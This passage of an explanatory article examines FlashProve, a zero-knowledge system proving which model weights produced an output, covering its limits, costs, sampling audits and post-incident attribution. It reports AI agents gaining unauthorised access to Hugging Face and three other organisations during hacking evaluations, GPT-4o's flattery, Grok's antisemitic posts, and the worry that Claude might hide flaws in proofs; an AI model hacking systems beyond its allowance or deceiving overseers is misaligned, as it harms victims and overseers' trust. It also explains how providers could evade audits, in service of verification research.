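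Song instead leaves the floating-point model unchanged. The prover shows that randomly chosen steps of the calculation are correct to within a margin for rounding. An honest provider should almost never fail, but the guarantee is weaker. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

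The better approach depends on the question. Song's margin seems acceptable for catching a host that routes whole requests to a cheaper model, since nearly all of the computation would be wrong. It is much less useful in a dispute over whether the model wrote "7" or "8".

### What no proof of inference covers

Faster hardware or a better integer model could remove the limits above, but others would remain because a proof of inference covers only how a model turns an input into an output.

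A valid proof does not show whether the reply is true or safe. If the committed model's top choice were 80 minutes, the proof for "80" would be just as valid as the one for "8". A reply that explains how to make a weapon could also have a valid proof.

A valid proof also does not show who wrote the input. The provider can write any string of tokens, run the model on it and prove the result. The proof shows that the model responds to this conversation in this way, but not that anyone had the conversation. If the proof checks only one token, even the earlier replies in the conversation count as input, and a person could have made them up.

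A valid proof also doesn't show when it was made. The provider works from a stored record, so it could make the proof a minute after the reply or a year later. Song describes the claim in FlashProve-Next as being about holding a valid record of the computation, not about which chip did the work. Other tools can narrow down the date. If the proof has to include a random number that the user has just chosen, the provider can't have made the proof before the user chose that number. A trusted timestamp on the finished file shows that the provider made the proof no later than the time stamped.

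Finally, the proof covers only the model, not the software that providers run around it, such as filters that remove text, search tools that supply text and agent programs that carry out the model's instructions. A proof could confirm that a model wrote a command to delete a folder without showing whether any program ran it. Song's list of exclusions includes the truth of what outside tools return, and text that other models write, such as summaries of private reasoning.

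According to 智东西, one use Anthropic suggests is for a provider to prove, before releasing a software patch, that a model had spent at least a million tokens examining it without finding a vulnerability. With the present window, that would take nearly 1,000 separate proofs. They would show that the attempts took place, and a reader could judge from the prompts whether the attempts were serious. But the provider chooses which attempts to prove, so it could leave out one that found a vulnerability.

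### How far to trust the proof system

All of this assumes that FlashProve works as designed. The best evidence for that is the set of Lean proofs, which cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. Lean checks every step, so a reader does not have to trust whoever wrote the proofs. The proofs still assume that FlashProve's hash function, BLAKE2b, is secure.

The Lean proofs cover the protocol, but users run programs that may not match it. According to 智东西, AI generated the working CPU and GPU code from the Lean version, and nobody has proved that the code is equivalent to it.

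The two checking programs reduce this problem for anyone verifying a proof. Pogorelec explains that Lean guarantees the slow checker accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast C++ checker has no such guarantee, but the two agreed on every test proof. That is good evidence that the C++ checker handles ordinary proofs correctly. It is weaker evidence that the checker would resist an attack, because an attacker would look for an unusual file that exploits a mistake, and the test proofs may not include anything like it. In an important dispute, it would be sensible to run the slow checker as well.

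A bug in Anthropic's prover, the program that makes the proofs, should not lead a sound checker to accept a false claim, because soundness has to hold against a prover that runs any program. But the bug could make honest proofs fail, and it could leak the weights, for example by reusing random numbers meant to hide them. The user's protection therefore depends mainly on the checker, while the provider's secrets depend on the prover, which has not been formally checked.

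Batched proofs may be zero-knowledge, but nobody has yet proved that they are. This gap is also mostly a problem for the provider and its customers. A company with secret weights that insisted on the formal guarantee would have to prove requests one at a time, at 17.6 tokens per second instead of 110.

### Auditing what Claude wrote

Claude's role makes these gaps more important. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Claude did much of the work of writing the papers and code, running the tests and reviewing the results. The papers are a 114-page account of the protocol and a 23-page technical report. About 95% of the code repository is Lean, which comes to nearly 400 MB, or more than 100,000 pages at 3,000 characters a page.

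No one is going to read all of that, but Anthropic says no one needs to, because people have to audit only the statements at the top. 杨 writes that human experts set six of them and left the reasoning underneath to Claude, with Lean checking each line. If Claude made a mistake in that reasoning, or even tried to hide a flaw, Lean should reject the proof.

This is right, but it relies heavily on the theorem statements. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it means what its authors intended. Rahul Dalal, one of FlashProve's authors, ran into this difficulty on an earlier project. His *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to formalise VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to proof systems like this one. VEIL relied on about 30 pages of new mathematics that had not yet been peer reviewed.

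Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own. Most of the human time went into the statements and definitions, including careful review over dozens of rounds. Dalal says the statements and definitions for a full cryptographic protocol can run to a thousand lines of Lean.

Some of the errors were easy to miss. Claude repeatedly confused the order of "for every" and "there exists". The definition of zero knowledge, for example, uses a simulator, an imaginary program that produces convincing proofs without knowing the weights. The guarantee is real if there exists one simulator that works for every set of weights. Swapping the order, so that for every set of weights there exists a simulator that works, makes the guarantee close to worthless, because each simulator could have the weights written into it. The two statements use nearly the same words, and Lean would accept a correct proof of either.

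Claude also defined cheating provers that were too weak, because they lacked information a real attacker would have by that stage of the exchange. A theorem about such provers can be true and still offer no protection against a real attacker. Dalal advises writing the statements and definitions by hand and using the AI only for the proofs.

The same experiment also gives reasons for confidence. The checking exposed an error in the VEIL paper, which had claimed perfect zero knowledge for a protocol that had only a slightly weaker form. Dalal's team never caught Claude taking a shortcut. When a mistake in a definition had weakened a theorem, Claude proved the intended, stronger version, although the weaker one would have been easier. The formalisation took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas formalising by hand often takes ten times as long.

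FlashProve follows some of this advice. People set the top-level statements, and the repository includes an interactive viewer to help readers check them. But six statements can depend on many definitions, including that of the integer model. If that definition were wrong, every proof could be valid and still describe the wrong calculation. The integer model agrees with the 16-bit model at more than 90% of positions, which is some reassurance because a badly wrong version would agree much less often, but this comparison would not reveal a small mistake.

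Anthropic's reply therefore seems reasonable for the protocol's logic, provided that cryptographers outside the project read the definitions as well as the six statements. It does not cover the C++ and GPU code, which Lean has not checked. An auditor who doubts the fast checker could write another from the published specification, which would take far less work than reading 400 MB of Lean.

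## What does proving cost, and how many replies would have to be checked?

A FlashProve proof takes about a minute of GPU time on its own, or a little over nine seconds in a batch. Anthropic measured this on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, with 24 CPU cores. The test used public 4-bit weights for Llama 4 Maverick, and each request filled the whole 1,024-token window.

智东西 gives the times for single requests and batches of 24. The speed for batches of 64 comes from Razzaq, who took it from the performance guide in the code repository.

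| Requests in the batch | Time for the batch | Time per proof | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 seconds | 58 seconds | 17.6 |
| 24 | 223 seconds | 9.3 seconds | 110 |
| 64 | about 530 seconds | 8.3 seconds | 123 |

According to the guide, batches of 64 are unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory, like the one in the test. They are also only about 10% faster per proof than batches of 24, so 24 is the more practical size. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a proof from a batch of 24 costs about 0.8 cents.

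The provider spends about 39 minutes preparing each commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving all of them would take one H100 nearly five years, so the preparation adds almost nothing to the time per proof. It would be a minor burden even for a provider that changed its weights every week.

Each proof takes up 18.78 MB, about 4,000 times as much as the text it covers. Checking one takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on a single thread, according to Pogorelec. Since the extra threads barely help, it is faster to check many proofs at once, with one on each thread. A machine with enough memory might check 24 proofs in about 21 seconds this way, instead of nearly seven minutes one after another.

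### The overhead of 72 to 94 times

To compare proving with ordinary use, Anthropic ran an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. Per GPU, proving a batch of 24 requests took about 72 times as long as processing them with vLLM. The ratio was about 94 when vLLM was handling the heaviest load in the test.

The comparison covers only part of a server's work. Anthropic's baseline counts prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, but not decode (Lockwood 2026, *What are KV caches really?*), in which it writes the rest of the reply.

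That is a fair baseline for the main test, because each proof checked only the first token after the prompt, and a server needs only prefill to produce that token. It is less suitable for proofs of whole replies. Decode usually takes more GPU time per token than prefill, because the model can't work on all the positions at once, so the overhead relative to the total GPU time for a long reply would be lower than 72.

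On the other hand, a better-optimised baseline would raise the ratio. In Anthropic's own figures, it rose from 72 to 94 because vLLM used its GPUs more efficiently under a heavy load, while the proofs took as long as before.

Caching could increase the overhead much further. Servers often store intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them for the next request in the same conversation. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduces a benchmark of AI coding agents in which more than 95% of lookups find stored results. If a server could skip 95% of prefill and the prover still had to work through the whole window, the overhead would be about 1,440 times instead of 72. This estimate is rough because the benchmark's conversations run to as many as a million tokens, far beyond FlashProve's window.

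Even with a faster baseline, a proof would still take 9.3 seconds of GPU time. Someone who needs a few hundred proofs can work from that figure and ignore the ratio, which matters to a provider that wants to prove a fixed share of its traffic.

### Other zero-knowledge systems

Constantin reports that, according to Anthropic's post, only one earlier system, the open-source project VerInf, had proved inference for Maverick. 智东西 reports that, for a text of 1,000 tokens, VerInf took 14.3 hours to make the proof and 17.7 hours to check it on 20 processor cores, and that the proof file was 93.6 GB.

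FlashProve's single-request time is nearly 900 times shorter than VerInf's, but some of that difference comes from hardware, because VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer much slower than an H100. The two proofs also covered somewhat different tasks. Proof size is a better way to compare the designs because it does not depend on machine speed, and FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller. At VerInf's 93.6 GB per reply, 299 proofs would fill 28 terabytes.

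Comparisons with other systems are looser still, because they proved different models.

| System | Model | Weights used per token | Published proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 58 seconds for 1,024 tokens, or 9.3 seconds in a batch of 24 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Chen and colleagues' compiler | LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token |
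| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 13 billion | 803 seconds per run of the model |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | at most 1.5 billion | under 25 seconds |

The figures for LLaMA-2 come from *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking inference when honest runs can give different results. *DiFR* also repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need about 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proving a reply of 2,000 tokens. That estimate seems too pessimistic because it multiplies the time for one run of the model by 2,000. A provider needs to commit to its weights only once and can prove a finished reply in a single pass, as FlashProve does.

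zkGPT's 25 seconds looks faster than FlashProve's 58, but GPT-2 is a small model from 2019. The more informative result in Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, is that their system was 185 and 279 times as fast as two earlier ones. At the May workshop on verifying AI development, Bing-Jyue Chen described similar progress across the field over the past two years. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, it makes real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

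Attestable, an Israeli AI security company, is FlashProve's closest commercial counterpart. 智东西 reports that Attestable published its own zero-knowledge system in August 2026, with results for Gemma 4 31B. Those results are not directly comparable with FlashProve's, because Gemma 4 31B has more weights than the 17 billion Maverick uses per token but far fewer than Maverick has in total.

Other projects divide the work differently. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves all the tokens a model generates from a prompt, a larger task than FlashProve's main test. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) splits inference into reusable operations, each with its own proof. *NANOZK* makes a separate fixed-size proof for each layer of the model. Checking one of these layer proofs takes 24 milliseconds, according to *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal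 survey. That figure and FlashProve's 17 seconds aren't comparable, because FlashProve's covers a whole model.

### How many checks it takes to catch a substitution

Few providers would prove every reply, because proving takes so much computation and storage. Suppose a provider serves 10 million requests a day, each the size of those in Anthropic's test. At the measured speeds, prefill would occupy about 15 H100s full time. Proving every reply would require about 1,075 more H100s, produce 188 terabytes of proofs a day and use up a commitment in less than two days.

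Checking a random sample is much cheaper. Suppose a share f of the replies comes from another model, and a check always exposes such a reply. One random check misses the substitution with probability 1 − f. All of n checks miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one substituted reply is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the provider swaps 1% of replies, 100 checks have a 63% chance of catching at least one swap, 299 have a 95% chance, and 459 have a 99% chance. If the provider swaps a small fraction f of replies, a 95% chance takes roughly 3 ÷ f checks.

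The table below shows the cost of a 95% chance, using full batches of 24 and checking each proof on a single thread.

| Share of replies swapped | Checks needed | GPU time | Proof files | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7 minutes | 0.5 GB | 10 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 48 minutes | 5.6 GB | 1.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.7 hours | 56 GB | 17 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3.2 days | 563 GB | 7.3 days |

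Generating 299 proofs takes 48 minutes of GPU time, which costs about $2.40 at $3 an hour. An auditor running 24 threads at once could check them all in about five minutes. The formal guarantee of zero knowledge covers only requests proved one at a time. A provider that insisted on it would need 4.8 hours of GPU time, which would still cost less than $15.

The formula does not include the total number of replies, so detecting a 1% substitution takes 299 checks whether the provider serves a hundred thousand requests a day or a hundred million. Sampling therefore adds little computation for large providers relative to their traffic. For the provider with 10 million requests, 299 proofs a day would add only about 0.2% to the GPU time for prefill.

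A provider might prefer to prove a fixed share of replies, such as one in 1,000. This adds 7.2% to prefill time at an overhead of 72, and 9.4% at 94. A provider with 10 million requests a day would make 10,000 proofs, which would keep just over one H100 busy and fill 188 GB. Checking that many would give a 95% chance of exposing, within a day, a substitution affecting only 0.03% of replies. A small host with 10,000 requests a day would make only 10 proofs a day and take a month to reach 299 proofs.

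Sampling is poor at finding rare events. If an intruder alters one reply, checking one reply in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of missing it. Sampling can also miss a substitution aimed at a few people. If a provider always gives a cheaper model to one customer who accounts for 0.01% of its traffic, an auditor sampling all the traffic would need about 30,000 checks to find the problem, but could find it with a few checks on that customer's replies.

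The formula also assumes that every substituted reply fails its check, which is unlikely if the proof covers only the first token. If the substitute model produces the same first token as the model it replaces half the time, only half of the substitutions are detectable, and the auditor needs 598 checks instead of 299. Checking every token would expose more substitutions without measurably increasing proving time.

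### Drawing the sample

If a provider knew which requests the auditor would check, it could run the expensive model on those and the cheap one on everything else. Every check would then pass, however many there were. The auditor therefore has to choose requests in a way the provider can't predict, so a rule such as "every thousandth request" would not work.

The auditor also has to draw the sample after the provider can no longer change the replies. FlashProve makes its proofs later, from a stored record. A provider that holds the only copy of that record could wait to see which requests the auditor picked, run the committed model on them and replace the original replies. The proofs would be valid, but they would cover replies that nobody received.

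A hash tree can prevent this, just as it fixes the weights. At the end of each day, the provider could hash every prompt and reply into a tree and publish the top hash. The draw would come next, and the provider would then supply the chosen records and their proofs. If the provider changed a reply after the draw, its record would no longer match the published hash.

The random numbers must come from a source outside the provider's control, such as the auditor or a public lottery. If they were derived from the published hash, the provider could make a harmless change to one record, such as adding a space, to get a new hash and a new sample. A provider that swapped 1% of replies would have a 5% chance of escaping 299 checks, so it would need about 20 tries on average to find a sample with no swapped replies. The Fiat–Shamir method derives random numbers from a hash in much the same way inside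 a proof, but there the chance of success is so small that retrying is hopeless.

The published tree does not show that the records are complete or genuine. A provider could leave out the requests it answered with the cheap model, or record replies that differ from the ones it sent. Customers could catch this by comparing their own copies with the tree. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes that devices attached to the network copy the traffic directly. The recordings are evaluated later in a separate step, for which zero-knowledge proofs are the proposal's tentative second choice, if they mature.

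The provider might also claim that it has lost a record or that the proving software crashed. The auditor would have to count each missing proof as a failure. Otherwise, the provider could avoid detection by claiming to have lost the records that would expose it.

### Allowing for honest mismatches

A single failed check is enough to expose a substitution if the provider serves the integer model, because an honest reply then always has a valid proof. If the provider serves the ordinary 16-bit model, one failure is not enough, given the mismatch rates of 6.8% and 9.4% that Anthropic measured.

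Suppose an honest provider is known to fail 6.8% of first-token checks, or about 20 of 299. A provider that swapped 1% of its replies would fail about 23, even if every swapped reply failed. Chance alone typically moves the count by four or five, so the difference is easy to miss. If the auditor allowed up to 28 failures, it would wrongly accuse an honest provider about 4% of the time and catch the dishonest one only about 12% of the time.

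To catch the dishonest provider 95% of the time, while wrongly accusing an honest one 5% of the time, the auditor would need about 8,400 checks. These would take 22 hours of GPU time and 158 GB of storage. If half of the swapped replies passed the first-token check, the auditor would need about 38,000. Large substitutions are easy to find, and about 120 checks would be enough if the provider swapped 10% of replies and all the swapped replies failed the check.

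These calculations assume that the auditor knows the honest failure rate exactly. The two rates measured on Wikipedia text differ by 2.6 percentage points, but swapping 1% of replies raises the failure rate by less than one point. An auditor who expected 6.8% on traffic whose true rate was 9.4% would accuse an honest provider, and more checks would make the auditor more confident in the false accusation. The auditor would first have to measure the rate on similar prompts, using replies known to come from the right model.

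Reducing the honest failure rate would be better. The looser test Anthropic used for whole replies should help, although it lets through more replies from a similar but cheaper model. Serving the integer model would bring the number of checks back to 299. If a provider will not do that, checks that need less computation and tolerate small numerical differences may suit routine monitoring better than FlashProve.

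## Can it tie a harmful output to a specific model after the event?

It can, but only if the companies involved kept the right records beforehand. A hypothetical case shows which records are needed. Pillbox is a health app whose maker rents a language model from a separate provider. A user with back pain asks how often to take paracetamol, and the app replies, "Take 1 gram of paracetamol every two hours." That comes to 12 grams a day, three times the usual adult maximum and enough to damage the liver. The user ends up in hospital, and an investigator has only a screenshot showing the question, the reply and the time.

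Pillbox's maker says it only passes on what the model writes. The provider says its model gives the right dose. Suppose the provider uses FlashProve and wants to help. It runs the model on the question in the screenshot, gets "every six hours" and sends the investigator a proof. The proof is valid but covers the wrong input, because Pillbox puts its own instructions before each question and the screenshot doesn't show them.

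### The records a proof needs

To prove anything about the reply the user actually saw, the provider needs everything in this table.

| What the proof needs | Who probably has it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The full input, including the system prompt and earlier messages | Pillbox's maker, perhaps also the provider | The proof covers a different conversation |
| The tokens of the reply | The provider, perhaps also Pillbox's maker | The investigator has to guess them from the screenshot |
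| The decoding settings | The provider and Pillbox's maker | Nobody can tell whether an unlikely token is suspicious |
| The exact weights | The provider | Nobody can make a proof |
| A commitment published before the incident | Anyone who saved a copy | The provider can choose the weights after seeing the complaint |
| A willing provider | – | The other records may survive, but no proof appears |

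The input has to match exactly. Many apps add the date, the user's profile or search results to each request, and any of these can change the answer. The fuller record Song proposes would include the templates that lay out a conversation, the model's hidden reasoning and anything outside tools returned.

The investigator also needs evidence that this input is the one Pillbox sent. Almost any model will write the dangerous sentence if asked to repeat it, and the proof of that reply would be valid. Pillbox's maker and the provider have opposite interests, so matching copies from both would be fairly convincing. A published hash of the day's records would be better, since neither company could change them after the complaint.

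The reply's tokens are easier to recover. The same sentence can be split into tokens in more than one way, and an app may remove formatting before showing the text. For a short reply, though, the investigator could try the likely versions.

Keeping the weights is cheap, since Llama 4 Maverick's 232 GB fits on an ordinary disk. But companies retire models, and a host may delete one that customers no longer use. The provider presumably also has to keep the files it made with the commitment, including any random numbers that hide the weights. If it lost those files, it could make a new commitment to the same weights, but the investigator would then need a reason to believe the weights hadn't changed.

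Without an earlier commitment, a provider could retrain its model to give the right dose, commit to the new weights and prove that they output "six". The proof would be valid but would provide no evidence about the model that answered the user.

A proof is useful even though an ordinary log normally names the model, because the name is only what the company's software wrote down. According to 智东西, Anthropic similarly says that if a developer claims a leading model has checked some software for flaws, a chat record can't establish which model did the checking. A proof links the record to a particular set of weights, but it can't replace the record.

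*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what companies should record about security incidents involving AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. It argues that companies should prepare for an investigation while they run a system, because some evidence cannot be reconstructed later. European law requires some logs to be kept for six months, but the paper warns that even this may be too short if an attacker compromises a system gradually. It may also be too short for Pillbox, whose user might not complain for a year.

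*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) likewise recommends that developers and the companies that deploy their models keep activity logs and system documentation, and give them to investigators on request. Public incident databases usually lack this material, which can include private conversations and a model's written reasoning.

### What a missing proof shows

If the provider gets the full record from Pillbox's maker and still produces no proof, the investigator might conclude that another model wrote the reply. That conclusion is weaker the more often a provider that ran the right model would also fail to produce a proof.

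Suppose the investigator initially thinks it equally likely that the committed model or another model wrote the reply, and that another model's reply never gets a valid proof. If the provider serves the integer model with greedy decoding, it might fail to prove a genuine reply only when it loses a record, perhaps once in 100 requests. A missing proof then raises the chance that another model wrote the reply from 50% to 99%. If the provider samples its tokens and can't prove 90% of its genuine replies, a missing proof raises the chance only to 53%.

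A valid proof clears a provider when a customer suspects it of substituting a cheaper model. In the Pillbox case, though, a valid proof would link the provider's model to an injury, so a provider that could produce one has a reason to claim that the record is lost. It might also have a legitimate reason to refuse, such as the user's medical privacy, because anyone who checks a FlashProve proof has to see the conversation.

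Under Song's proposal, a provider would publish its rules for refusing proofs and a log of outages. Song includes these so that a missing proof reveals nothing about the model's secrets, but they would also help an investigator check a provider's excuse for not producing one. If the provider said an outage on the night of the incident had prevented the proof, the log should include that outage.

### Proving that a model did not write something

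The provider might instead say that its model wrote "every six hours" and that someone changed "six" to "two" before the reply reached the user. With the integer model and greedy decoding, the provider could prove the first claim. It would take the full input, add the reply up to the word "every", and prove that the highest-scoring next token is "six". Since the rules allow only one top token, the committed model can't have picked "two" at that point.

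This is the same kind of proof as in Anthropic's main test, and it takes about a minute of GPU time. It needs only one position where the reply differs from the model's choice. The result applies only to this version of the model and this conversation. With a different system prompt, the same weights could have written "two".

It also applies only if the live service did what the integer model does, and an ordinary service's output may vary from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services can give different answers to the same question even when a customer asks them to always choose the most likely token. The same thing happens when people run open-source serving software on their own machines.

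An honest server could therefore have written "two" while the prover gets "six". Rounding can't explain a large gap between the words' scores, so the investigator would want to know the size of the gap, but a proof that gives only the top-scoring word doesn't include it.

Sampling makes a denial much harder to prove. Suppose "six" had a 99.9% chance of being chosen and "two" had 0.1%. If Pillbox answers this question 5,000 times a day, it will tell about five users a day "two". Even if the provider proves that "six" was overwhelmingly likely, its model could still have produced the reply that put someone in hospital.

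A service could still support a denial in some cases. Many services discard the least likely tokens before sampling, for example by keeping only the top 40. If records confirm that the service did this, proving that "two" ranked below 40th would show that correctly working software could not have chosen it. A service could also fix its random choices in advance, as Sable does with a number from the user, so that the model has only one possible reply. Song's proposal commits the provider to a sampling rule and key, but its proofs tolerate so many wrong tokens that a reply with one altered word would pass.

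Models are easier to tell apart on a longer text. If one model gives each token a 70% chance on average and another gives each a 50% chance, the first is about 400 trillion times as likely to write a particular text of 100 tokens. An investigator who can run both models on the exact input can therefore tell them apart with great confidence, even with sampling. But if the candidates are two versions of one model whose probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.01 per token, one version is just 2.7 times as likely as the other to write the 100 tokens. This method is also poor at detecting a single altered word, since the other 99 tokens still fit.

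No provider can prove that its model has never written a given sentence, because some user may have asked the model to repeat it. The provider could search its logs and find nothing, but how convincing that is depends on how complete the logs are.

### Which causes a proof can separate

In the case where nobody altered the reply, the investigator gets the system prompt and finds a dosing table that an employee of Pillbox's maker typed in. One line reads "paracetamol: 1 g every 2 hours". The provider proves that the model produced the whole reply from that input. It then corrects the line to 6 hours, runs the model again and proves that the reply becomes "every six hours".

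Both proofs use the same commitment and their inputs differ by one character, so with greedy decoding they show that the typing error changed the answer. The investigator could run the same experiment through the provider's ordinary service, but would then have to trust that the provider had not changed the model since the incident.

Other causes leave different traces. Here is what an investigator would find in each case, assuming the provider kept full records, the service always picks the top token, and rounding makes no difference.

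| Cause of the harm | Can the provider prove the harmful reply? | What the investigator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Yes | Why training had this effect |
| Bad instructions | Yes, and the instructions are visible in the input | Who wrote them, and whether the model should have objected |
| False text from a search tool | Yes, and the text is visible in the input | Whether the tool really returned it |
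| A fault in the serving software | No, if it changed the reply | What went wrong, and whether it was a fault at all |
| Tampering with the reply or the weights | No, if it changed the reply | Who did it, and how |

A proof separates the first three causes from the last two fairly well. If the committed weights produce the harmful reply, the investigator can focus on the weights and the input. If they produce something else, the problem probably arose between the weights and the user. An accidental fault and tampering look the same at this stage, so the investigator would turn to server logs. Many failures across unrelated customers in the same hour would suggest a fault, while one altered reply to one person would look more like an attack.

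Harm can also come from what an app does with a correct reply, such as ordering too many tablets. A proof of inference doesn't cover the app's actions.

Identifying the weights that produced an output doesn't explain why they produced it, either. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI knew exactly which version was at fault and nobody disputed it, so a proof of a flattering reply would only have confirmed that. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI's own staff. The company concluded that several training changes that looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together.

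### Grok's posts in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI traced the behaviour to a software update "upstream" of the bot, which was active for 16 hours and which the company said was "independent of the underlying language model". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI said that an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led Grok to copy the tone of other people's posts, including extremist ones.

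Before xAI gave this account, outsiders had more than one possible explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted that xAI had recently changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek also thought Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed.

Proofs could have tested part of xAI's explanation. If xAI had committed to Grok's weights in June, it could have proved that posts from before and during the 16 hours came from those same weights. That would have ruled out a change to the weights as the cause. The bad instruction would have appeared in the input, and xAI could have rerun Grok without it and proved that output too.

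But unchanged weights can still contribute to a harmful output. The same proofs would have shown that Grok's weights produced praise for Hitler when given an instruction about tone. Another model might have ignored the instruction or refused. No proof of inference could therefore support a claim as strong as "independent of the underlying language model."

A dated record of changes to the instructions might have been more useful. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar episode two months earlier, when a change to the system prompt led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Song's proposal includes the provider's hidden instructions in the commitment, so changing them would require a public update. Outsiders could see when the instructions changed, but couldn't read them.

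### Claude's serving faults in August and September 2025

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was saving money. In a post-mortem quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load and blamed "infrastructure bugs alone".

InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. The first sent requests to servers set up for a different context window. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third was a compiler bug in the step that finds the highest-scoring tokens, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

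Users who reported these problems were probably talking to the right model. If Anthropic had been able to prove replies from its live service, many of those corrupted by the TPU setting or the compiler bug would have failed, because the committed weights would not have produced those tokens. The effect of the routing bug is less clear, because the proof would have been valid if the wrong servers ran the same weights and got the same answer.

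Customers could not have distinguished the failures from a switch to a cheaper model. Anthropic could have rerun the affected requests and proved that the committed weights gave normal answers. That would have ruled out a fault in the weights, but it would not have shown what ran when the requests were first served. Engineers would still have had to find the wrong setting and the compiler bug.

Routine checks might have shown sooner that something was wrong. Eighteen random checks in the worst hour would have had a 95% chance of including an affected Sonnet 4 request. Anthropic said the complaints were hard to interpret because the bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the list of affected models was still growing on 12 September, when Anthropic added Claude Opus 3. A record of which replies failed, on which model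 and at what time, would have given the engineers a better starting point than complaints about quality.

### Agents that broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI then announced that its models were responsible. They were being tested for hacking ability at the time.

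OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. OpenAI identified the models after noticing unexpected behaviour and investigating it. The victim's records, though detailed, were not enough to identify them.

FlashProve would not have changed this. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but not the prompts they received or the tokens they wrote. It also didn't know which company to ask. A proof can confirm that a suspected model wrote a text, but it can't identify which model to suspect. A company is also unlikely to publish a commitment for a secret research model.

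After OpenAI came forward, proofs could have helped outsiders check its account of which model did what. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. The encrypted weights can still be used for a later proof, which would be impossible if they had been deleted. If each of the 17,000 events came from one model call of at most 1,024 tokens, proving them all would take about 44 hours on one H100, and the proofs would take up 319 GB. Real agents usually work with much longer texts, so FlashProve couldn't prove these events today.

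Even a complete set of proofs would not cover what happens between model calls. Pustozerova and colleagues want incident records to cover what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, which tools it uses and which tasks it hands to other agents. An attacker could plant a false note in an agent's memory on Monday, and the note could lead to harm on Friday. Friday's proof would include the note as part of the input but not show where it came from.

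OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*, Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, and neither it nor the victims had noticed them at the time.

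The first review missed a batch of transcripts, which delayed the discovery of a fourth incident until Anthropic found them in August. SecurityWeek dates the incident to January 2026 and attributes it to an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved during development. The transcripts were enough to identify the model that precisely.

### Why identity does not settle fault

Knowing which model was involved left most questions about these incidents unanswered. Anthropic explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. As is normal for such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released versions.

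A proof could confirm that a particular checkpoint received that false statement and wrote a particular command. It could not show who made the configuration mistake, who should have caught it, or whether Claude had enough evidence to realise that the systems were real. Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR access to transcripts and allowed its employees to share confidential information. Answering questions about decisions and supervision requires that kind of access.

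Ezell and colleagues borrow an approach from aviation, where investigators look beyond a pilot's mistake to the cockpit conditions, supervision and organisation behind it. In the Pillbox case, the proofs establish that the provider's model wrote the dangerous dose and that the typing error changed its answer. Pillbox's maker entered the wrong number and apparently didn't test the result. The provider supplied a model that repeated a dangerous dose without flagging it, although it may have warned customers not to use the model for medical advice. Each company's share of the blame depends on what it promised, what it knew and what precautions it could reasonably have taken.

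## Can an auditor confirm that the tested model is the one being served?

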